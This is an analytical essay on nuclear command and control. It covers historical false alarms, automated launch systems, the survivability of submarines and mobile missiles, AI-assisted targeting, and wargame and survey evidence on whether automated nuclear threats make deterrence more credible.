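The best-documented case of such fear is the Soviet war scare of 1983, and automation had little to do with it. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials shared the fear to varying degrees. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), an American review later concluded that Washington might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The Soviet Union's own VRYAN program, rather than American software, made its leaders more afraid.

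### Accidents on one side and on both

Even if a rival's automatic launcher never tempts anyone to strike first, it might fire by mistake. If the chance of a false launch is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 0.1 per cent for each automated side:

| | Chance of at least one false launch in 30 years |
|---|---|
| One side automated | 3.0 per cent |
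| Both sides automated | 5.8 per cent |

The second figure assumes that the two systems do not affect each other. A state that automates because its rival has done so leaves the first 3 per cent risk in place and adds almost as much again. To justify the added risk, the new system would have to prevent some other disaster at least as likely, such as a deliberate attack that only an automatic reply would deter and that has a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year.

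Nobody knows the value of *p*. Perimeter has gone 41 years without a false launch, but a system with a 7 per cent chance of a false launch each year would have about a one-in-twenty chance of going that long without one. Perimeter has also spent nearly all that time switched off, waiting for a preliminary command, so the record is even weaker evidence about *p*.

A policy can cause more accidents without raising the risk of war. Schelling drew this distinction in discussing American bombers that stayed in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. They might crash more often than bombers on the ground, but a president who knew that some of them would survive an attack had less need to react to an ambiguous warning. A dead hand that fired only after nuclear explosions could reduce the pressure to react in the same way. A machine that fired on warning would add accidents without reducing that pressure,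 because it would have to act on the same evidence that a leader under less pressure would want to check.

### What delay did in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The American and Soviet false alarms are the nearest thing to evidence about what an automatic launcher would have done.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack during a computer test had got onto the live display, and engineers could never reproduce exactly how. Popular accounts instead blame a man who loaded the wrong training tape. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. By the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles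 after six minutes, and the commanders decided against retaliating.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, nearly passed on one of these alarms to the president. His military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the attack was real and that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this night to November 1979, while Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association places it on 3 June 1980 (Kimball 2019).

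A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the June alarm. NORAD's computers sent routine messages that normally reported "000" missiles launched, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command received warnings of two, and then 200, submarine-launched missiles. Its bomber crews started their engines before officers found that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. The false alarm recurred three days later. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert but that "human safeguards" would stop anyone from taking an irreversible step.

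Brown had a point, but people were not the only safeguard. In these cases the errors arose in the computers between the sensors and the screens, and officers found them by checking the sensors directly. A program that required satellites and radars to agree would also not have launched, but one that took its data from NORAD's computers, as the screens did, would have treated the false attack as real. The decisive protection was an independent check and the few minutes it took, and a designer can build both into an automated system.

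These alarms came on quiet nights, which helped. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that jumpier officers might have launched bombers, or worse, if the alarm had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. A month before the November alarm, a radar in Oregon had mistaken an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a conference to assess the threat, according to the National Security Archive.

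In the most famous false alarm, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a launch of American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he had several reasons. The computer showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage. He distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out that the alarm came at a tense time, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

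Many accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, and Horowitz writes that war "could have easily resulted" if he had trusted the machine. Podvig disagrees. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he writes that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it to himself. There were at least three layers of command above him, up to the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that someone would have recognised the error. Even if nobody had, the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command, and the forces would then have waited for nuclear explosions. Chatham House likewise credits Petrov with helping to avoid a possible preliminary command.

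Podvig's account is better because it rests on how the Soviet system worked, not on the assumption that Moscow copied American launch procedures. Petrov's decision still mattered, since he did not know what his superiors would do and the system's designers were proud that computers assessed the data instead of people. But on Podvig's account, the main safeguard was the policy of waiting for explosions before launching, rather than Petrov's hunch.

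Petrov's first reason also shows what a person can add, because he judged the five missiles against a general idea of how a war would start. A programmer could write that idea into software but would have to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it by opening an attack with only five missiles.

A state that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates can avoid a mistaken launch even if its warning system raises a false alarm and an officer believes it. A state that launches on warning avoids that mistake only if the system or the officer is right within minutes. This difference does not depend on how quickly the rival can launch.

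### When the rival's speed does count

A state that rides out an attack no longer has to decide before the first warheads land, but it must decide while its remaining weapons and communications last. That depends partly on how quickly the attacker can find and hit them, so a faster rival can leave it less time. In a hypothetical case, if the rival's analysts need six hours to find a surviving command post in satellite photographs, the defender has about six hours to use it. If software finds the post in twenty minutes, the defender loses most of the time it gained by waiting. Militaries have already begun to speed up targeting. Agahi reports that the United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets during the 2026 war with Iran, which significantly reduced targeting time.

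Automation could also speed up a conventional war enough to frighten a nuclear power before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Horowitz thinks leaders may fear losing so fast that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use, and that this could push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation. The Arms Control Association adds that AI-planned strikes on nuclear-related sites could provoke a nuclear reply. As a reason for doubt, Horowitz says that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat. He considers the danger greater where nuclear and conventional forces share a command network, because an attack on one force's command is then also an attack on the other's.

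Here a rival's automation puts real pressure on a slower state, although the rival has automated targeting, not launch. The threat is to the weapons and links that the attacker could find and destroy, and letting a machine choose the response would protect none of them. How much pressure this creates depends on how well software can track submarines and mobile missiles.

The other exception arises when two warning systems react to each other. In Schelling's model, two states' calculated fears of attack did not compound, but their reactions to imperfect warning did. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly demand less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees this and lowers its own standard of evidence, which gives the first state a reason to lower its standard again.

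A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each side starts with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a false launch and adds *k* times the other side's chance. If both settle at *x* per cent, then *x* = 0.1 + *kx*, so *x* = 0.1/(1 − *k*). The values are illustrative, and the last column applies only if the two sides' errors are independent once the levels have settled.

| How strongly each side reacts (*k*) | Yearly chance for each side | Chance of a false launch by either side in 30 years |
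|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.2 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 0.9 | 1 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 1 or more | No stable level | Grows with every round |

Schelling found that a rival with a sensitive warning system is more likely to attack by mistake but also harder to surprise, so attacking it by accident would do a state more harm. The state may respond by becoming more careful, which would weaken the spiral.

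People can produce a spiral in which each side reacts to the other's alerts without any automation, but automation could make it faster than the checks that have stopped false alarms so far. After the alarms of 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and set off a "chain reaction". One official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. In 1979 the link between the American alert and any Soviet reaction seems to have been weak. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained privately to Carter of "a tremendous danger" after reading about the alarm in the press, and the National Security Archive is unsure whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything at the time.

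Suppose instead that Soviet software had detected the American fighters taking off and raised Soviet readiness within two minutes. American sensors could have picked up signs of this a minute or two later, while officers were still waiting for satellite data. The Soviet reaction to the false alarm would have seemed to confirm it. Such a loop would require automating only the detection of the other side's alerts and the response to them, not the launch.

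Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023) considers a related danger, "flash escalation", in which a clash between autonomous weapons spreads to nuclear systems. It gives two reasons this escalation might be slowed or stopped. Autonomous weapons often operate where communications are poor, which would slow it, and nuclear powers have fought one another before without using nuclear weapons. The first reason applies less to nuclear warning networks, which have better communications than a battlefield drone.

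Agreements could help, but Schelling saw that they would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count radars but cannot see how much evidence it takes for an officer, or now a program, to raise the alarm. Once both sides had gone on alert, they would also have to agree on which stood down first, since that side would be exposed. Schelling suggested planning for this before a crisis.

One state can weaken the loop by itself. If it stops reacting to its rival's readiness in the table's worst stable case, where *k* is 0.9, its own yearly chance of a false launch returns to 0.1 per cent, its rival's falls to 0.19 per cent, and the 30-year risk drops from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. The state becomes more likely to miss a real attack, a risk it can accept only if enough of its weapons, and someone able to order their use, would survive the attack.

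## Whether the weapons and the orders to use them would survive

The number of American weapons that would survive an attack is easier to estimate than the chance that someone could still order their use.

### What would be left at sea

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, part of the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Notebook, that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. About 400 are on missiles in silos, 970 on submarine missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 at air bases in Europe. If a surprise attack destroyed every silo, every bomber base and both submarine ports, the United States would be left with its submarines at sea.

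The Navy has 14 missile submarines and usually keeps eight to ten of them at sea. Each carries up to 20 missiles, and each missile carries four or five warheads on average, which makes about 90 warheads per boat:

- 8 boats × 90 warheads = 720
- 10 boats × 90 warheads = 900

That is between two fifths and half of the warheads the United States deploys. Nearly all of them have a yield of either 90 or 455 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. The Congressional Research Service counts around 1,000 warheads on 12 operational boats, or 83 per boat, which would leave a similar number, about 670 to 830.

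Only four or five of the boats at sea are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, so 360 to 450 warheads could be fired immediately. The other boats would need hours or days to get ready, a delay that matters only to a president who wants to reply within half an hour. If an enemy somehow sank half of an eight-boat force, 360 warheads would remain, and even a single surviving boat would carry 90.

These figures will probably fall. The Navy plans to replace the 14 boats with 12 new ones that carry 16 missiles each, and the first could arrive as late as March 2029. If the Navy keeps the same share of boats at sea and the same load on each missile, those seven to nine boats would carry about 500 to 650 warheads. The Navy could make up the difference by loading more warheads, since each missile can carry up to eight, but an enemy would still have fewer boats to find.

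### Following submarines

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (*International Security*, 2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear weapons were becoming easier to destroy. States protect their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press held that accurate warheads were making hardening less effective, and that better sensors and data processing were doing the same to hiding. The claim about accuracy is well supported. Kristensen and colleagues describe new American fuzes that make warheads more effective against their targets, and according to budget documents, the Navy's modernised Trident missile can destroy hardened targets. The claim about sensors, which is the one that involves AI, is much less certain.

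Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined whether AI could help a state take away a rival's second strike, first in *Foreign Affairs* and then at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. They distinguish three ways to do this: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable its command system, or build defences that stop whatever it fires. They think AI could help with all three, but doubt that it will give a state the confidence to attack.

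AI might help find submarines from the faint traces they leave. A submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement may leave a slight wake that radar satellites could detect. No single trace is reliable, but software could combine them with intercepted messages and reports from underwater drones, and might notice a pattern that analysts miss.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so hunters depend on low-frequency sound, which currents and layers in the water distort. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. A dense network of drones would help, but most drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some of the sensors would also have to sit in waters where an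 opponent could sabotage them. The opponent could jam the sensors or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker.

An attacker that finds a submarine has to keep track of it. A day after the attacker loses contact, a boat moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 220 kilometres of its last known position, an area about the size of England and Wales. The attacker would have to track every boat at once, as Horowitz and colleagues pointed out, and any mobile missiles on land. China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. The table shows the chance that the attacker misses at least one target, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

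| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that at least one of 8 submarines survives | Chance that at least one of 132 mobile launchers survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 99.6 per cent | Practically certain |
| 90 per cent | 57 per cent | Practically certain |
| 99 per cent | 8 per cent | 73 per cent |

The submarine column shows the weakness of putting so many warheads on a few boats. An attacker who could destroy each boat with 99 per cent confidence would probably get all of them. Nothing suggests that anyone is close to that figure, but a single breakthrough could put them all at risk. The calculation also assumes that each boat's chance of survival is independent of the others'. But a new sensor that worked on one American submarine would probably work on the rest, since they are all of the same class. Similarly, a decoy that fooled the software once might fool it every time.

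The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, which Winter-Levy cites, found that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but Soviet leaders could have overestimated how safe their submarines were, which is the mistake Wohlstetter warned about. Geography protects American submarines better, because they sail straight into the open ocean from both coasts.

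Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure what would happen if AI improved too quickly for rivals to respond. Even then, they argue, a president considering an attack would have to trust software to locate every weapon, and nobody could check it by rehearsing the attack. That should restrain a cautious attacker, but it may not reassure the defender.

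### Striking mobile launchers

Missiles on trucks are easier to find than submarines, as the Arms Control Association's writers also expected. Satellites can photograph them, analysts have pictures of many models from parades, and the United States probably already collects more images than its analysts can examine. Machine learning is good at sorting such images.

A moving launcher still has to be hit, however. The attacker knows where it was when last seen, and it may have moved in any direction since. The possible area grows with the square of both its speed and the time that has passed. Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead can wreck a launcher anywhere within an area of 50 square kilometres:

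| Launcher's speed | Time from last sighting to detonation | Area it could be in | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30 minutes | 700 km² | 14 |
| 60 km/h | 30 minutes | 2,800 km² | 57 |
| 60 km/h | 15 minutes | 700 km² | 14 |
| 60 km/h | 5 minutes | 80 km² | 2 |

Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed, so Winter-Levy lists driving faster among the cheap countermeasures, along with netting over roads and decoy trucks. Software that halves the delay cancels the effect of doubling the speed. But a missile from a nearby submarine still takes around 15 minutes to arrive. At 14 warheads per launcher, an attack on 132 launchers would need about 1,850 warheads, more than the United States deploys. To use fewer, the attacker would need to watch each launcher continuously and correct the weapon's aim in flight.

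The table favours the launcher, because real launchers mostly keep to roads that can bear their weight. They also spend much of peacetime in garrisons, where they are nearly as easy to hit as silos, so their safety depends on leaving in time. A state that relies on them therefore has a reason to want early warning of a crisis, but it does not need to fire within minutes once they have dispersed.

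A state with mobile missiles can also try to blind the satellites that search for them. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile missiles, to cover their movements, according to its defence ministry. Kristensen and colleagues think one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites. In a war, either side might shoot down satellites, which would reopen gaps in surveillance that software had closed.

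### How Russia's and China's forces compare

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | About 3,700 | About 4,400 | About 620 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 400, all in silos | About 324, in silos and on trucks | 475 launchers: 343 silos and 132 on trucks |

Russia's submarines carry about 704 deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues assume that two of the 13 boats are usually under repair, which leaves about 64 warheads on each of the other 11. Russia also has mobile missiles, so an attacker would have to solve two different tracking problems at the same time.

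Bombers have been the least secure part of Russia's nuclear force. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers. Satellite pictures since then show few Tu-95s at three of the bases and the newer Tu-160s scattered among several airfields. Russia responded by moving its aircraft out of reach rather than preparing to launch them faster.

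China's forces are harder to judge because China appears to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). A surprise attack in peacetime could therefore catch the missiles without warheads. Kristensen and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because war would probably follow a period of tension in which crews could mount the warheads. They also say that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation from launchers dispersed in tunnels across China's mountains.

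The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) counts about 188 warheads for China's mobile intercontinental missiles. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of the launchers, 13 would remain, with perhaps 19 warheads if China had armed them in time. That is far fewer than the United States would have left. But the attacker might still lose several cities, and its missile defences would have to stop every warhead to avoid losing any. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

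China's submarines add less security than America's. Chinascope, which follows Chinese affairs, says they patrol mostly in the South China Sea and would have to pass through straits full of sensors to reach the open Pacific. The voyage is less necessary with the newer JL-3 missile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says may reach the American east coast from waters near China. China could then protect its submarines close to home, but an enemy would have a much smaller area to search.

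A Chinese exercise in November 2021 shows how vulnerability can produce haste. Officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The normal procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire from where they were. The report did not say whether the unit was nuclear. The commander was responding to an incoming missile, and it made no difference to him whether a computer or an officer had fired it. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal might make China's leaders less worried about survival and so less likely to overreact. If so, the buildup that alarms Washington could reduce one pressure towards hasty launch, although the new silos add another such pressure.

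### What a decapitating strike must achieve

An enemy that could not destroy the submarines might try to stop the order from reaching them. It would need to kill or isolate the president and every successor who could be found, and break every link that could carry an order, including those in the air. It would also have to keep those links broken, because a submarine that hears nothing on the first day could still receive an order weeks later. American missile submarines stay out for 77 days on average, and one patrol lasted 140. The enemy would have to be confident, too, that no fallback arrangement would work.

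The United States has arranged its command system to make each of these tasks difficult. If the president dies, authority passes by law to the vice president, then the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. The airborne command posts are hard to find from the ground because the curve of the Earth limits the range of radar. The Navy reaches submarines with very low radio frequencies, which penetrate a short way into seawater. A few very large ground stations transmit them, as do aircraft that trail antenna wires several kilometres long. The same aircraft can launch the silo missiles if the underground control centres are destroyed.

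Seawater hides submarines but also makes them hard to contact. The ground stations are large, fixed and few, and an enemy would surely target them. The aircraft could take over, but they need runways, fuel and crews, and even with refuelling they can stay up for days at most, which is shorter than a submarine patrol. The weakest point is probably the line of succession. Someone has to find out who is alive, reach that person, confirm their identity and explain the options, perhaps after the capital has been hit. Winnefeld feared this. More software for detecting missiles would not help with any of these problems.

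Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker might disable warning sensors or delay an order, which could give it time to hunt for mobile launchers. He sees three obstacles. Command networks are among the best protected that a state has, and they run on varied software and some old equipment. The attacker would have to stay inside them for a long time, and if discovered, the intrusion could look like the start of a war. The attacker also could not test the attack on the real target, so it would not know beforehand how well the attack would work. States will use AI for defence too, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

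Lalwani says that some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon. They are easy to find, so better software adds little to the threat.

China's ability to order a launch may be more vulnerable than its missiles. China told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026 that its nuclear command was "highly centralized". Outside analysts describe an alert sequence in which base commanders may launch only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission. This protects strongly against unauthorised use, but an enemy who disabled or cut off the commission could leave surviving missiles without an order to launch. It is unknown whether China has a fallback.

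### A wargame about losing command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (*International Organization*, 2023), offers evidence on how people behave when they doubt their own command system. In a wargame with 580 players, groups acted as the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied between groups whether the state could use a cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was open to such an attack.

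The researchers wanted to know whether uncertainty about the technology would frighten players into striking first or make them careful, or whether confidence in a cyber weapon would tempt them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

Fear of a cyber attack on their own command system did not push wargame players into using nuclear weapons first. Its effect was slower and less direct, as some players who feared losing command wanted to give launch authority to lower commanders in advance or to automate the launch. The greater danger came from groups that had the cyber weapon and trusted it too much, because they fought more aggressively against the rival's nuclear forces.

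These players had a reason to automate that did not depend on the rival's automation, so vulnerability alone can be enough. Soviet planners similarly built Perimeter because they feared losing their leaders. But the game does not establish that vulnerability matters more than imitation, because the researchers did not vary whether the rival had an automatic system. The players also decided in groups, so there were far fewer decisions than players, and none of them would have had to live under the system they proposed.

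The game also suggests how one side's confidence in AI could lead the other to automate. A state that thinks its software can disable the rival's command system may attack that system early in a war. If the rival expects this, it has a reason to make it possible to launch without its leaders.

### Remedies for a weak command system

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
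| Hardening and duplicate links | Losing the means to send an order | High cost, and a weakness that nobody has noticed |
| Succession | The death of the leader | Delay, or two people who both claim authority |
| Pre-delegation | The death or isolation of all leaders | A launch by an officer who is mistaken or disobedient |
| Dead hand | The same, and officers who will not act | A launch caused by a fault or a false signal that nobody can stop in time |

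Hardening and succession do not make a mistaken launch more likely, because the order still has to come from someone with full authority. That is a good reason to try them first. They may not be enough for a small state whose leaders are only a few minutes' missile flight from an enemy.

Pre-delegation makes some retaliation very likely. Suppose that ten submarine commanders may fire if their country has been destroyed, and that each is only 50 per cent likely to do so. The chance that at least one fires is 99.9 per cent. Now suppose that communications fail in a crisis without any attack, and that each commander has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the country is gone. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is 9.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever several commanders can act alone, each additional one makes both retaliation and a mistaken launch more likely.

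Britain's letters of last resort carry the same risk, since a submarine commander must judge whether Britain has been destroyed, but he can take his time because his submarine does not need to fire quickly. A dead hand that waits for nuclear explosions also has time, and its machinery does not panic or disobey, but it can't notice when a situation makes no sense. If the system passes launch authority to a crew, as former officers say Perimeter does, the crew can notice, and the system becomes a form of pre-delegation with an electronic lock.

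A state that fears decapitation needs an order to retaliate that will remain after its leaders are gone. Winnefeld's delayed order and the letters both provide one, as long as the submarines and a means of reaching them survive. The state doesn't need the software Lowther and McGiffin propose to choose the reply.

### Why silos still hurry the president

Neither the submarines nor better communications remove the deadline in Blair's timetable, which exists to save the 400 silo missiles.

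Losing the US silo-based missiles would not decide a war. The United States has 450 silos, 50 of them empty but ready for use. An attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would need 900 to destroy 400 missiles. That is half of the roughly 1,796 warheads Russia deploys. Russia would then have about 900 left, and the United States would have 720 to 900 at sea. China has 620 warheads, too few for such an attack.

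By the earlier calculation, a president who values saving the silo missiles at one twentieth of the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake should fire only when he is more than 95 per cent certain that the attack is real. A few minutes of sensor data might make him that certain, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also convinced some officials.

The pressure persists, however, because officers will give the president the launch-under-attack option and tell him when it expires. American guidance issued in 2024 also calls for deterring Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, and planners facing three adversaries will not readily give up 400 warheads.

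The pressure could increase now that New START has expired. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports in *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) that the Air Force tested a Minuteman missile with two warheads in March 2026, where the treaty had led it to deploy one. With two on every missile, the same 900 attacking warheads would destroy 800 warheads instead of 400. An attack would be more tempting, and the president would lose twice as many warheads by waiting. The United States would have added to the pressure itself, even if no rival had automated anything.

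Firing early has a further danger when the target is not Russia. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that even Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman, could reach China, North Korea or Iran without crossing Russian territory. A president who launched from the silos against China would therefore send missiles towards Russia, whose doctrine allows it to respond with nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a ballistic missile attack. Submarines can fire from other directions, and more than 60 per cent of American deterrent patrols now take place in the Pacific.

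Supporters of the silos make a serious argument that without them, an attacker could destroy most American nuclear forces outside the submarines at sea by hitting a few ports and bomber bases. With the silos in place, the attacker needs 900 more warheads and has to strike the middle of the United States on a scale that no president could mistake for a limited attack. But the silos use up those warheads whether or not the missiles inside have been launched, so the United States could keep them and still wait to launch. The Air Force does not expect to replace the last Minuteman until 2052, so American presidents will probably face this choice for decades.

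## Whether automated threats give a rival leverage

Automation could give a rival an advantage by making its nuclear threats easier to believe, even if it shortened no other state's decision time and endangered no other state's submarines. Other states might then give way in a crisis, and a government that expected to keep giving way might want to automate its own forces.

### Making a suicidal threat believable

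A government that carried out a nuclear threat against a country able to retaliate would bring about its own destruction, so the other side may ignore the threat. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear threats have achieved much beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought anyway.

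Schelling offered a way round the problem in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A state can take steps that make nuclear war more likely through events nobody fully controls, and leave its opponent to decide whether to keep running the risk. It does not have to claim that it would choose war. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window will win, provided the other driver can still steer.

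Governments can give up some control over nuclear escalation by giving launch authority to junior officers, making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, or putting weapons on high alert. In each case somebody must still decide to fire, and that person can refuse. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz argue that an automatic launcher goes further, because a computer will carry out a ruinous threat unless its programmers instruct it to account for the harm of nuclear war.

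The target of such a threat has to compare two losses. Let *v* be what it would lose by giving way, *L* the harm of a nuclear strike, *p* the chance of a strike if it resists, and *a* the chance of a strike by mistake if it gives way. Resisting costs *pL* on average, and giving way costs *v* + *aL*. The target should give way if

***p* − *a* > *v*/*L***

Suppose that a country values an ally's territory at one fifth of the harm of a nuclear strike, and that *a* is zero. If it thinks a human leader has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out his threat, it should resist. If it is sure that it faces a machine with a 90 per cent chance of firing, it should give way. It should also give way if it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the machine exists and is switched on. In that case *p* is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent threshold, so a bluff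 could work.

In the formula, a machine that might fire whatever the target does raises *a* as well as *p*, which gives the target less reason to obey. The owner could reduce that danger by keeping an off switch, but the target might then resist, expecting the owner to use it.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took this reasoning to an extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Apart from the risk of coding errors, the device seemed ideal for deterring a direct attack.

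He then imagined a version to deter lesser provocations, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything Moscow must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

Kahn described Doomsday Machines to show what was wrong with them. He expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own, and both governments to race to publish their codes first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. He also objected that any failure would kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene.

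According to the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. The Doomsday Machine does well on the first four criteria but fails on control. Kahn thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even give way "to the point of surrender", than buy one.

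Besides moral and political revulsion, Kahn's main reason for expecting neither superpower to build a Doomsday Machine was that both were status quo powers with too much to lose. That reason would not apply to a state that wanted to move a border by force. Kahn was also considering a machine that would destroy the world, whereas a modern government could automate a threat to fire a single warhead.

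### What MPs and the public said they would do

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of this kind on British members of Parliament (MPs) and members of the British public. Their scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia invades Estonia, which Britain and the rest of NATO have promised to defend. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

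In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he also announces that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated one they confirm that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should join in crossing it. They ran the experiment three times:

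| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Does the text say who makes the final decision? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change; about 39 per cent in both versions |
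| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Down; 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9 per cent | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

After the first study, the researchers dropped the sentence about the final decision because a real system might include an override and they wanted a harder test. The public still found automated threats more credible, but the evidence that people would give way became weaker.

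The effects are modest. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read. This fits the formula, because a 12-point rise in *p* changes the answer only for people whose *v*/*L* lay within that range. Everyone else would either accept the higher risk or refuse even the lower one.

The results on accidents are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the first study, respondents' estimate of the chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line rose by 12.3 points. Their estimate of the chance that it would fire by mistake if NATO did not cross it rose by slightly more. On average, *p* − *a* did not increase, so automation gave them no additional reason to obey. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would persuade Putin to switch the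 machine off. If he would leave it running to protect his gains, Britain would give up Estonia and still face the risk of an accident.

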